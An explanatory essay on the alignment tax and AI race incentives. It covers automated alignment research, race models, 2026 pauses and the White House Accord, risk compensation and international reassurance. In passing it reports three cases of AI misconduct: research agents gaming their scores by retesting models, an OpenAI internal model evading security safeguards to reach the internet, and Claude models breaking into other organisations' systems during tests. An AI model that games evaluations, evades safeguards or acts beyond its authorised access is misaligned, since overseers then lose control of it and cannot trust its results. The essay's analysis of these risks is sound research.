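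For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour, received scores on three to five tests and shared the results. Each test measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these figures. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40 per cent, so the agents could not neglect any test. A separate AI monitor read their code and blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

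The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The automated methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 per failure, not counting the processors that trained the models.

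Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model to align a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

These methods may carry a performance tax, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every fall was within the margin of error, and the check could miss a loss of about 11 points. But if the training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The results are not independent, because they share the same 200 prompts and several share a starting model, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

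A bigger limitation is that every failure in the study already had tests. When the agents trained against only one test, their improvements did not generalise, so success depended on people having built several good tests. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no tests at all, and that some may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment slow. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. In 2.4 per cent of cases the agents cheated, mostly by retesting the same model in case it scored higher by chance. More serious cheating might involve tampering with the evaluation itself.

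There is no agreed test of this kind for supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to apply AI agents to scalable oversight, in which the agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* points out that many researchers work on present and next-generation models in the hope that those models will help align later ones. Much of the case for a low future tax therefore depends on research that AI has yet to do.

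Carlsmith thinks such research would still need time. Suppose people would need five years to find an alignment method, and dangerous systems are two years away, so developers would have to pause for three years. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the method takes 6 months and the dangerous systems take 2.4 months, so the necessary pause shrinks to less than 4 months. But if one of the five years is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, and capability research has no such wait, the method takes almost 17 months and the pause has to last more than 14. In both cases, automation would make restraint on pace much easier to bear, but restraint would still be necessary.

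A fairer test of automated research would give agents a hard problem whose answer people already know, but which the agents can't use to score their own work. If agents solved several such problems honestly, and their fixes lasted through extensive further training, the alignment tax would be less likely to reach a high peak. If their scores kept rising while serious incidents in real use stayed as common as before, the agents would be getting better at the tests without lowering the tax.

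## When would developers pay the tax without being forced?

If the alignment tax is low, some developers may align their systems before any law or treaty requires it. Without a regulator, the earlier compliance condition no longer includes a penalty. A self-interested developer then aligns its systems only if the gain from skipping alignment is smaller than the added risk to itself plus whatever customers, insurers or investors will pay for safety. That gain depends on how many rivals are in the race, how close they are and how they respond.

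### A usable method and someone who will pay for it

A developer cannot adopt a method that only its rival knows. OpenAI and Anthropic published how they trained models on human feedback, and people preferred the resulting answers, so other companies knew how to use the method and had a commercial reason to do so.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves, so a high θ means a high alignment tax. When θ is close to zero or negative, the tax is small or absent, which may happen if only safe systems sell. The paper's example is the self-driving car, since few people would buy one that was capable but unsafe.

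The same parameter, θ, determines whether cheaper computing power would lead developers to build safer systems. In the model, performance grows with the computing power used for it, raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the computing power used for safety, raised to the power α, and fall with performance, raised to the power θ. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing power by *c*, the odds change by a factor of *c* raised to the power α − θβ. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the developer quadruples both amounts, the odds rise by 41 per cent when θ is 0.5 but fall by 29 per cent when θ is 1.5.

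When developers are identical, cheaper computing power therefore makes them safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if it is above. Government chip subsidies would encourage voluntary safety work only where the alignment tax was already low. Jensen and colleagues checked this and their other results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them.

Customers reward only the safety they can see. They will drop an assistant that gives bad answers, but they can't know whether it would resist correction in a situation nobody has tested. Liability could provide some of the missing incentive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race for AGI in which competition can push firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even when they expect to lose money. It finds that well-designed private liability would still deter unsafe deployment. The paper argues that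 this works even though extinction would leave nobody to sue, because a misalignment failure could cause either limited damage or extinction, and a developer can't tell beforehand which it will be. Precautions taken for fear of paying for limited damage therefore also reduce the risk of extinction.

An insurer could price that liability. If it put the chance of a $10 billion claim at 1 per cent for an unaligned system and 0.2 per cent for an aligned one, the fair premiums would differ by $80 million, and the developer would accept any alignment tax below that. But the insurer would need a reliable way to tell the two systems apart, and developers still lack the costly proof of alignment this requires.

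### Believing in the danger and bearing the harm

A developer that believes AGI is dangerous may still race to build it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

For example, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals' race creates a 20 per cent risk of one. If the firm stays out, its expected payoff is −20. If it joins, the risk rises to 22 per cent, but the firm gets a one-in-six chance of a prize worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then −22 + 0.78 × 50/6, or −15.5. The firm therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

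Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the commercial prize from that of the shared danger. The model follows three AI companies from the first system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety work and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain. Arriving earlier raises a company's chance of winning the prize, from a third when all three are level to 55 per cent when it is a year ahead of both rivals.

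Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce danger before a company will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Companies acting together would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, while a racing company would require 8.3. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

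The table shows what happens if either of the last two pressures disappears. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation of the three companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
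| A common rule sets one pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate how incentives interact and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so only the later rows are results. Those results also depend on the starting risk. When Gan starts from 25 per cent, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain. The common rule is also drastic, cutting capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power. If the companies could accept no more than 12 months of delay, the best common pace would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

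Gan's model also shows that a low alignment tax might do little to restrain the pace of development. Suppose every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. This would cost the companies nothing in the model, because Gan leaves income from customers out of their payoffs. They would still raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which by Gan's formula would bring the finish forward to about 16 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. If the companies also coordinated their pace, it would fall to 4.1 per cent. Coordinating their pace while spending only 5 per cent on safety would lower it to 5.8 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement comes from slowing down.

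### Few rivals and a comfortable lead

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues first hold the industry's total resources fixed. As more firms split those resources, they shift them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the university where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can put more into both safety and capability. The summary also reports that a cautious public AI project could lead private firms to take more care.

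In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. He assumes that each newcomer brings its own computing power, so the two models reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Their results can differ if Gan also assumes that every newcomer adds its own danger. Each company may then do less research as the number of companies grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he tested. Neither model uses data on how AI companies have responded to a new competitor.

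A long lead should let a developer pay the tax and still win, as in the earlier race to a finish line. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as anyone likes. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it stops worrying about performance and spends its cheap computing power on safety. The result assumes that the developer gains nothing from finishing sooner once its rivals have dropped out.

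A modest subsidy can do harm. If a government helps a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, the rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the extra danger. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, helping the more careful developer is reliably better when its rival thinks safety is far easier than it is. Between those cases, the better choice depends on how steeply safety trades off against performance. A government that wanted to create a safe leader would therefore need to know which developer was careful and give it a large lead.

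### How people behaved in a simulated race

Most of this reasoning comes from models of ideally rational players. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of real people play rival technology companies online. They recruited 471 people, and their main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Han also co-wrote the earlier race model in which careless developers work faster than careful ones.

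In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved the player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, with a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

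Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction. The rate of unsafe choices differed by only 0.03 standard deviations between the two risk levels. People chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, under the 10 per cent maximum, which the researchers added later. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the statistical tables support this result.) A larger private risk therefore encouraged some caution, but raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made almost no difference.

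The rival's last move mattered more. If it was unsafe, a player's odds of being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This result appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's move.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. When both had just been unsafe, the player in front was estimated to be slightly more likely to stay unsafe. The researchers found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

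The experiment therefore supports making rivals visible to one another more than it supports long leads. Visibility also carried a risk, because people who saw a competitor cut corners tended to do the same. The participants were online volunteers playing for points, who are a poor substitute for company boards, and their choices could hurt only themselves, whereas an AI developer puts everyone at risk.

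### When one company slows down alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about a company that goes first. If it can convincingly commit to safer, slower work, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

Gan finds a weaker response. When one of his three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. Because everyone's computing power keeps growing, this delays them by just two months. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a fall equal to 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the careful company arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent.

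The rivals' response to restraint also depends on how much a company keeps if it loses. After a small act of restraint, the two rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In Gan's main calibration, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. A pledge to move at the common pace would not last in his model, because each company that made it would gain by breaking it.

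In the model, companies would voluntarily choose the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of what it added. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals would read the results too. A company would also have to give up the head start that motivates it to race.

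### Pauses and promises in 2026

AI companies made several attempts at restraint in 2026, and each offers some evidence of what they will give up for safety. By August the race between them seemed to have slowed. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the preceding weeks to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. Siegler added that AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind, so a company that slowed down could still be overtaken.

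In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The pause shows that a leading company will accept a loss once its own system has visibly failed, but it is weak evidence that a company would do so before a failure, when restraint would be most useful.

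On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of a December article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost at once that the industry should slow down, and that Elon Musk also supported this. Donald Trump was sceptical, as was the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models need. A company gives up almost nothing by agreeing with an essay, so these replies show which leaders accepted the argument but not what they would sacrifice for it.

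The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. All six signed together, so none had to go first. But Gan points out that they set no penalty for breaking the promise and left themselves free to develop as fast as they liked. Nvidia could sign even though its chief executive opposed a slowdown. The Accord also does not require the companies to publish their audit results.

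The Accord is closer to a restraint on method than a restraint on pace, though it does not ban unaligned systems. The companies promised safety checks that did not slow them down, which fits the claim that developers accept safeguards that burden them little more readily than delay. The Accord came in the same month as OpenAI's incident, but the idea of common standards was older. Siegler mentions that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already proposed a body to test models across the industry.

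Anthropic took a more costly step in the autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. Amodei explains in his second essay on pacing, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He says no incident or credible suspicion of one caused the delay. Still, Anthropic had fresh evidence of the danger, because it had recently found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

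This is an example of the time tax. Anthropic held itself to a methodological standard that it did not yet meet, so it had to slow down while it caught up.

The delay was at least six weeks. Amodei calls that very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month one. But in Gan's calibration, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals would lower a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 31 per cent. The size of the sacrifice therefore depends on how much a short head start matters, which nobody has measured.

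The delay also set research back by less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It also said it would extend the delay if security was still not good enough in January.

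Anthropic added a second, less burdensome restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Suppose the new model would make this research 20 per cent faster. Work that takes 14 days without the model would take 11.7 days with it, so Anthropic would lose a little over two days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would delay the research by 10 to 15 days for each model.

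OpenAI published its own essay within hours, but it did not offer a matching delay. In the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a flexible limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they pass each stage. One measure they propose is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that companies calculate this differently, so rivals could not easily use it to check on each other.

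Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, but on the same day a broker recommended them and the company joined an important share index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it could afford to wait more easily than a company short of cash. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slower development could even suit investors, because each new model costs far more than the last.

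That makes developers' motives hard to judge. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can call for such rules out of self-interest and still intend to obey them.

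Timing may matter too. Fudenberg and Koh describe evenly matched firms that both pause while their systems' capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety, but race once the gap is large. If companies behave this way, a pause becomes less likely the longer they race.

The companies that accepted these delays do not expect goodwill to be enough. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance, and OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose to faster ones. The two companies also cannot safely agree to slow down together, because competition authorities might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

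## Could cheap alignment make rivals race harder?

Developers and states hold back partly because they fear what they might build, so a cheap alignment method that reduces this fear may also weaken their restraint. For example, if such a method had already met Anthropic's standard for alignment and security, the company would have had little reason to delay its next training run. Cheap alignment could also make winning the race more valuable and a rival's AI more frightening.

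### Spending safety on capability

People often respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. The World Economic Forum describes a virtual-reality study in which roofers took 55 per cent more risk when they wore full safety gear. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but a later reanalysis found numerous errors in his work. According to doc.surf's *Risk compensation*, further studies generally found that people offset less than half of a measure's direct benefit.

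Competition can strengthen the effect. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe explore this in their safety-performance tradeoff model. The research group Modeling Cooperation introduces the model with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and tell every company and government. The group asks why the systems in use could still be as dangerous as before several years later.

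In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. Higher performance helps it beat its rivals but makes a disaster more likely. The discovery shifts the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer. But each company can trade some of that extra safety for more performance, and its rivals must do the same to keep up. This can cancel out the whole safety gain. The total risk could even rise, though Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

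The safety benefit of cheap alignment lasts if companies cannot turn it into performance. A company that cares little about safety may already be at what the model calls the performance boundary, where further gains would cost too much. Safer methods then reduce the risk. A more cautious company still has room to speed up, so a small improvement in safety methods may only make it more reckless. Cheap alignment would therefore do the most good among companies that were not already restraining themselves. A large enough improvement helps in both cases, because cautious companies eventually reach the boundary too.

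### A safety breakthrough in numbers

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows that a single developer with no rivals can behave the same way. The developer chooses a level of capability, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where e is about 2.718. More safety work therefore lowers the risk at any given level of capability, and doubling it lets the developer double capability at the same risk.

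If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Otherwise it gets nothing. Its expected payoff is

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

which is highest when *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is below *k*, the developer builds nothing.

Suppose *k* is 5 and a breakthrough raises *S* from 10 to 20. Before the breakthrough, the developer chooses a capability of 5 and accepts a 39 per cent risk of catastrophe. Afterwards it chooses 15, and the risk rises to 53 per cent. If it had stayed at 5, the risk would have fallen to 22 per cent. The developer's expected payoff rises from 6.1 to 9.4, but anyone who gains less from its capability may be worse off.

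Trammell then adds an upper limit on capability. The table applies his formula to several limits, starting from the same 39 per cent risk.

| Highest capability available | Capability chosen after the breakthrough | Risk after the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 22% |
| 8 | 8 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 39% |
| No limit | 15 | 53% |

With a limit of 8, the developer uses up almost two-thirds of the safety gain by adding capability, and with a limit of 10 it uses up all of it. Once the developer can't add any more capability, further safety work starts to lower the risk. With a limit of 10, doubling *S* again to 40 would bring the risk down to 22 per cent.

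The effect is therefore small when developers are already close to the most capability they could use. Aviation shows both stages. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because flying more recklessly would have saved passengers only a little time and money. A close AI race looks more like stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win and where Trammell reports especially strong evidence of compensation.

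Trammell does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI. He suggests that training on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. But in 2024 he guessed that safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much, and that risk compensation would grow once systems offered enormous rewards at great risk. The pauses of 2026 suggest that those concerns have begun to slow them down. A company that waits for better safeguards will speed up as planned when it gets them, which is harmless if the safeguards are good enough for whatever it builds next.

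It is much more harmful if the developer overestimates them. Suppose the breakthrough in the example does nothing, but the developer believes it has doubled *S*. The developer still moves from 5 to 15, and the true risk rises from 39 to 78 per cent. Since developers struggle to prove that a system is aligned, a cheap method that looks better than it is could be worse than no method. Safety research that reveals danger has the opposite effect. One reader replied to Trammell that much technical work helps developers agree on how large the risk is, which makes the most optimistic of them less likely to press ahead.

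### States that stop waiting

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study the same problem between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology. In every round, it can wait or use a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version available to a state gives it the best chance of winning, but is also the most dangerous because the state has had the least time to understand it. Waiting gives both states a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the third level can win with no risk of disaster.

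Each state loses 1 in a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader has reached the second level and the laggard is still at the first. The leader can also use a less powerful version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The overall risks in the table follow from the paper's assumptions for this example.

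| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the less powerful version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the less powerful version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 17% |
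| 10% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 11% |

Reducing the danger of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because both states stop waiting. Even at 10 per cent, a disaster is almost three times as likely as it was at 22 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because where the model allows several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous one.

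In this model, greater enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals already use the most powerful technology they have, so the research can't make them much less cautious. Safety research is most likely to backfire between moderate rivals who had been waiting to use their most powerful technology.

The danger also depends on how far behind the laggard is and how much it fears losing. A laggard waits if it is too far behind to have much chance of winning or does not greatly fear losing, and the race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up. But a laggard that fears losing and has technology good enough to win may gamble on it at once. That laggard becomes more cautious if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Until then, the leader may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard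 causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can substantially reduce the danger, or work on a less powerful version so that states will choose that instead. This advice conflicts with a treaty on method, which works only if every party has the safe method. One solution would be to share the method only when the parties also accept a limit on what they build with it.

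### A more valuable victory

In that model, enmity stays fixed as the technology becomes safer. In practice, better alignment could make it matter more which country wins. It hardly matters who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, but a country that can control the one it builds may be able to decide what happens to everyone else.

Suppose a country values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.2 and a loss of control at 0. If any superintelligence has only a 10 per cent chance of staying under its builder's control, winning is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 more than losing. If alignment raises that chance to 90 per cent, winning is worth 0.72 more. A programme that improves the country's chance of winning by ten percentage points becomes nine times as valuable, so the country should be willing to spend far more on it.

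The country may understand the risks perfectly and still race harder, because victory is now worth having. How hard it races depends on how it expects its rival to behave after winning. If it valued its rival's victory at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the difference between winning and losing would be only 0.09, even with the better alignment. A believable promise to share the benefits and leave the loser alone could therefore remove most of the added pressure to race.

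The same prize gives the country a reason to keep aligning its systems, since it can benefit from a superintelligence only if it controls it. As in the earlier two-country game, the country would rarely gain by skipping alignment if the alignment tax is small.

### When the rival's AI obeys its owner

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how other governments might react if the United States seemed likely to develop powerful AI well before anyone else. These governments might fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get what it wanted from every other country, and use it to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call trampling. Patell and Guest are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a government could act on the fear anyway. It might start a preventive war, even at the risk of a nuclear one,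 or develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up.

It could have this fear even if private companies built the AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

Cheap alignment would make a rival government worry less that American AI might escape control and harm everyone, but more that it would do exactly what Washington ordered. A treaty that guaranteed only that each side's AI obeyed its owner would not address the second worry.

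Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint by showing that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival. This kind of restraint limits how a country uses AI, whereas restraint on method or pace limits how it develops AI. They see two main obstacles to making such a promise believable. Any penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain once it had overwhelming power. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones.

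Many of the usual ways to show good faith therefore fail. Making a large sacrifice in advance proves little, since an aggressive government would do the same to avoid being attacked while it finished its system. A public promise is weak if voters don't mind their leaders breaking their word to an adversary, or if other countries can no longer punish those leaders for it.

A more promising option is a deposit, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But the deposit might have to be enormous, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

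A government could also build AI that refuses to help it dominate other countries, even when ordered to. This differs from alignment in Christiano's narrow sense, because the AI would sometimes have to defy its operator. But the technical problems overlap, so research that made AI follow fixed rules reliably could help reassure rivals as well as prevent accidents. Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI would refuse such orders, and a rival would also need to verify that the government had no secret AI that would obey them.

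Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival expects that a preventive war would remove the threat but do it a fifth as much harm as being trampled. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use it, the combined chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Reassurance that lowered only the last figure to 50 per cent would bring the total down to 18 per cent, so an attack would no longer be worthwhile. But if a breakthrough in alignment then convinced the rival that a controllable, decisive AI was more likely to be possible, raising the first figure to 80 per cent, the total would rise to 24 per cent and an attack would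 be worthwhile again.

### Safety that makes the fall higher

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument against safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

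The AI version of the argument assumes that a serious failure will happen, which the paper defines as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. It also assumes that the failure will probably do more harm if AI is more powerful when it happens, and that safety work delays the failure until AI is more powerful. If people should avoid actions they expect to make things worse, they should not do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

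An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The counterargument is that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last steps towards perfect reliability are the hardest. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could cause a disaster.

The argument can hold even if the late failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm and a late one 100, and safety work replaces a certain early failure with a possible late one. The work then increases expected harm if the chance of the late failure is above 1 per cent. If the late failure would be only ten times as bad as the early one, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent. Even moderately good safety work could therefore increase expected harm.

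A stronger objection is that an early failure may not stop AI development. If developers fixed the immediate fault and carried on, as Christiano fears they would, withholding safety work would add an early disaster without preventing the later one. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether people might learn from a failure, but reply that the same reasoning applies to each new round of development. Their reply doesn't settle whether a small disaster early on would make a large one later less likely. They accept that some safety measures could both help prevent a disaster and reduce its harm, and that these might be worth having even if development went further as a result.

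In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the people it criticizes mainly want a pause, which the chalk does not represent because a pause would keep the climber near the ground. Another pointed out that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method, so withholding one might not slow them down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible policies if their argument is right. Their argument therefore supports limiting the pace of AI development more than it supports abandoning safety work.

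### Different effects on method and pace

Most of these pressures give developers little reason to break a rule that requires safer methods. The developer in Trammell's model has every reason to use the safer method, and a country that wants to control a superintelligence needs alignment to do so. But the rule may improve safety less than its supporters expect, depending on how they write it. If it requires only a particular alignment technique, developers can comply and use the added safety as room to build more capable, riskier systems. A limit on total risk would prevent this. In Trammell's example, a maximum risk of 22 per cent would hold capability at 5 after the breakthrough, though regulators would need to measure risk far better than anyone now can.

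Cheap alignment makes a limit on pace harder to accept. Before the breakthrough, the developer chooses a capability of 5, so a ceiling at that level doesn't reduce its expected payoff. Afterwards it would prefer 15, and the same ceiling lowers its expected payoff by about 18 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms race when danger is low is consistent with this, and a state that fears a rival's obedient AI has a further reason to refuse a limit.

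The ceiling is now worth more to everyone else, because it keeps the risk at 22 per cent when the developer's own choice would raise it to 53 per cent. That is a reason to negotiate a ceiling on pace before alignment becomes cheap, while cautious parties would give up little by signing. It is also a reason to include penalties for leaving, because those parties will be more tempted to leave once alignment is cheap.

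## Did cheap alternatives make earlier treaties possible?

Governments have previously had to decide whether to restrict a harmful technology before its replacement was ready. In Montreal in 1987, they agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Almost every country ratified the Montreal Protocol, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent. In Kyoto in 1997, governments agreed to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and China and India accepted no limits under it.

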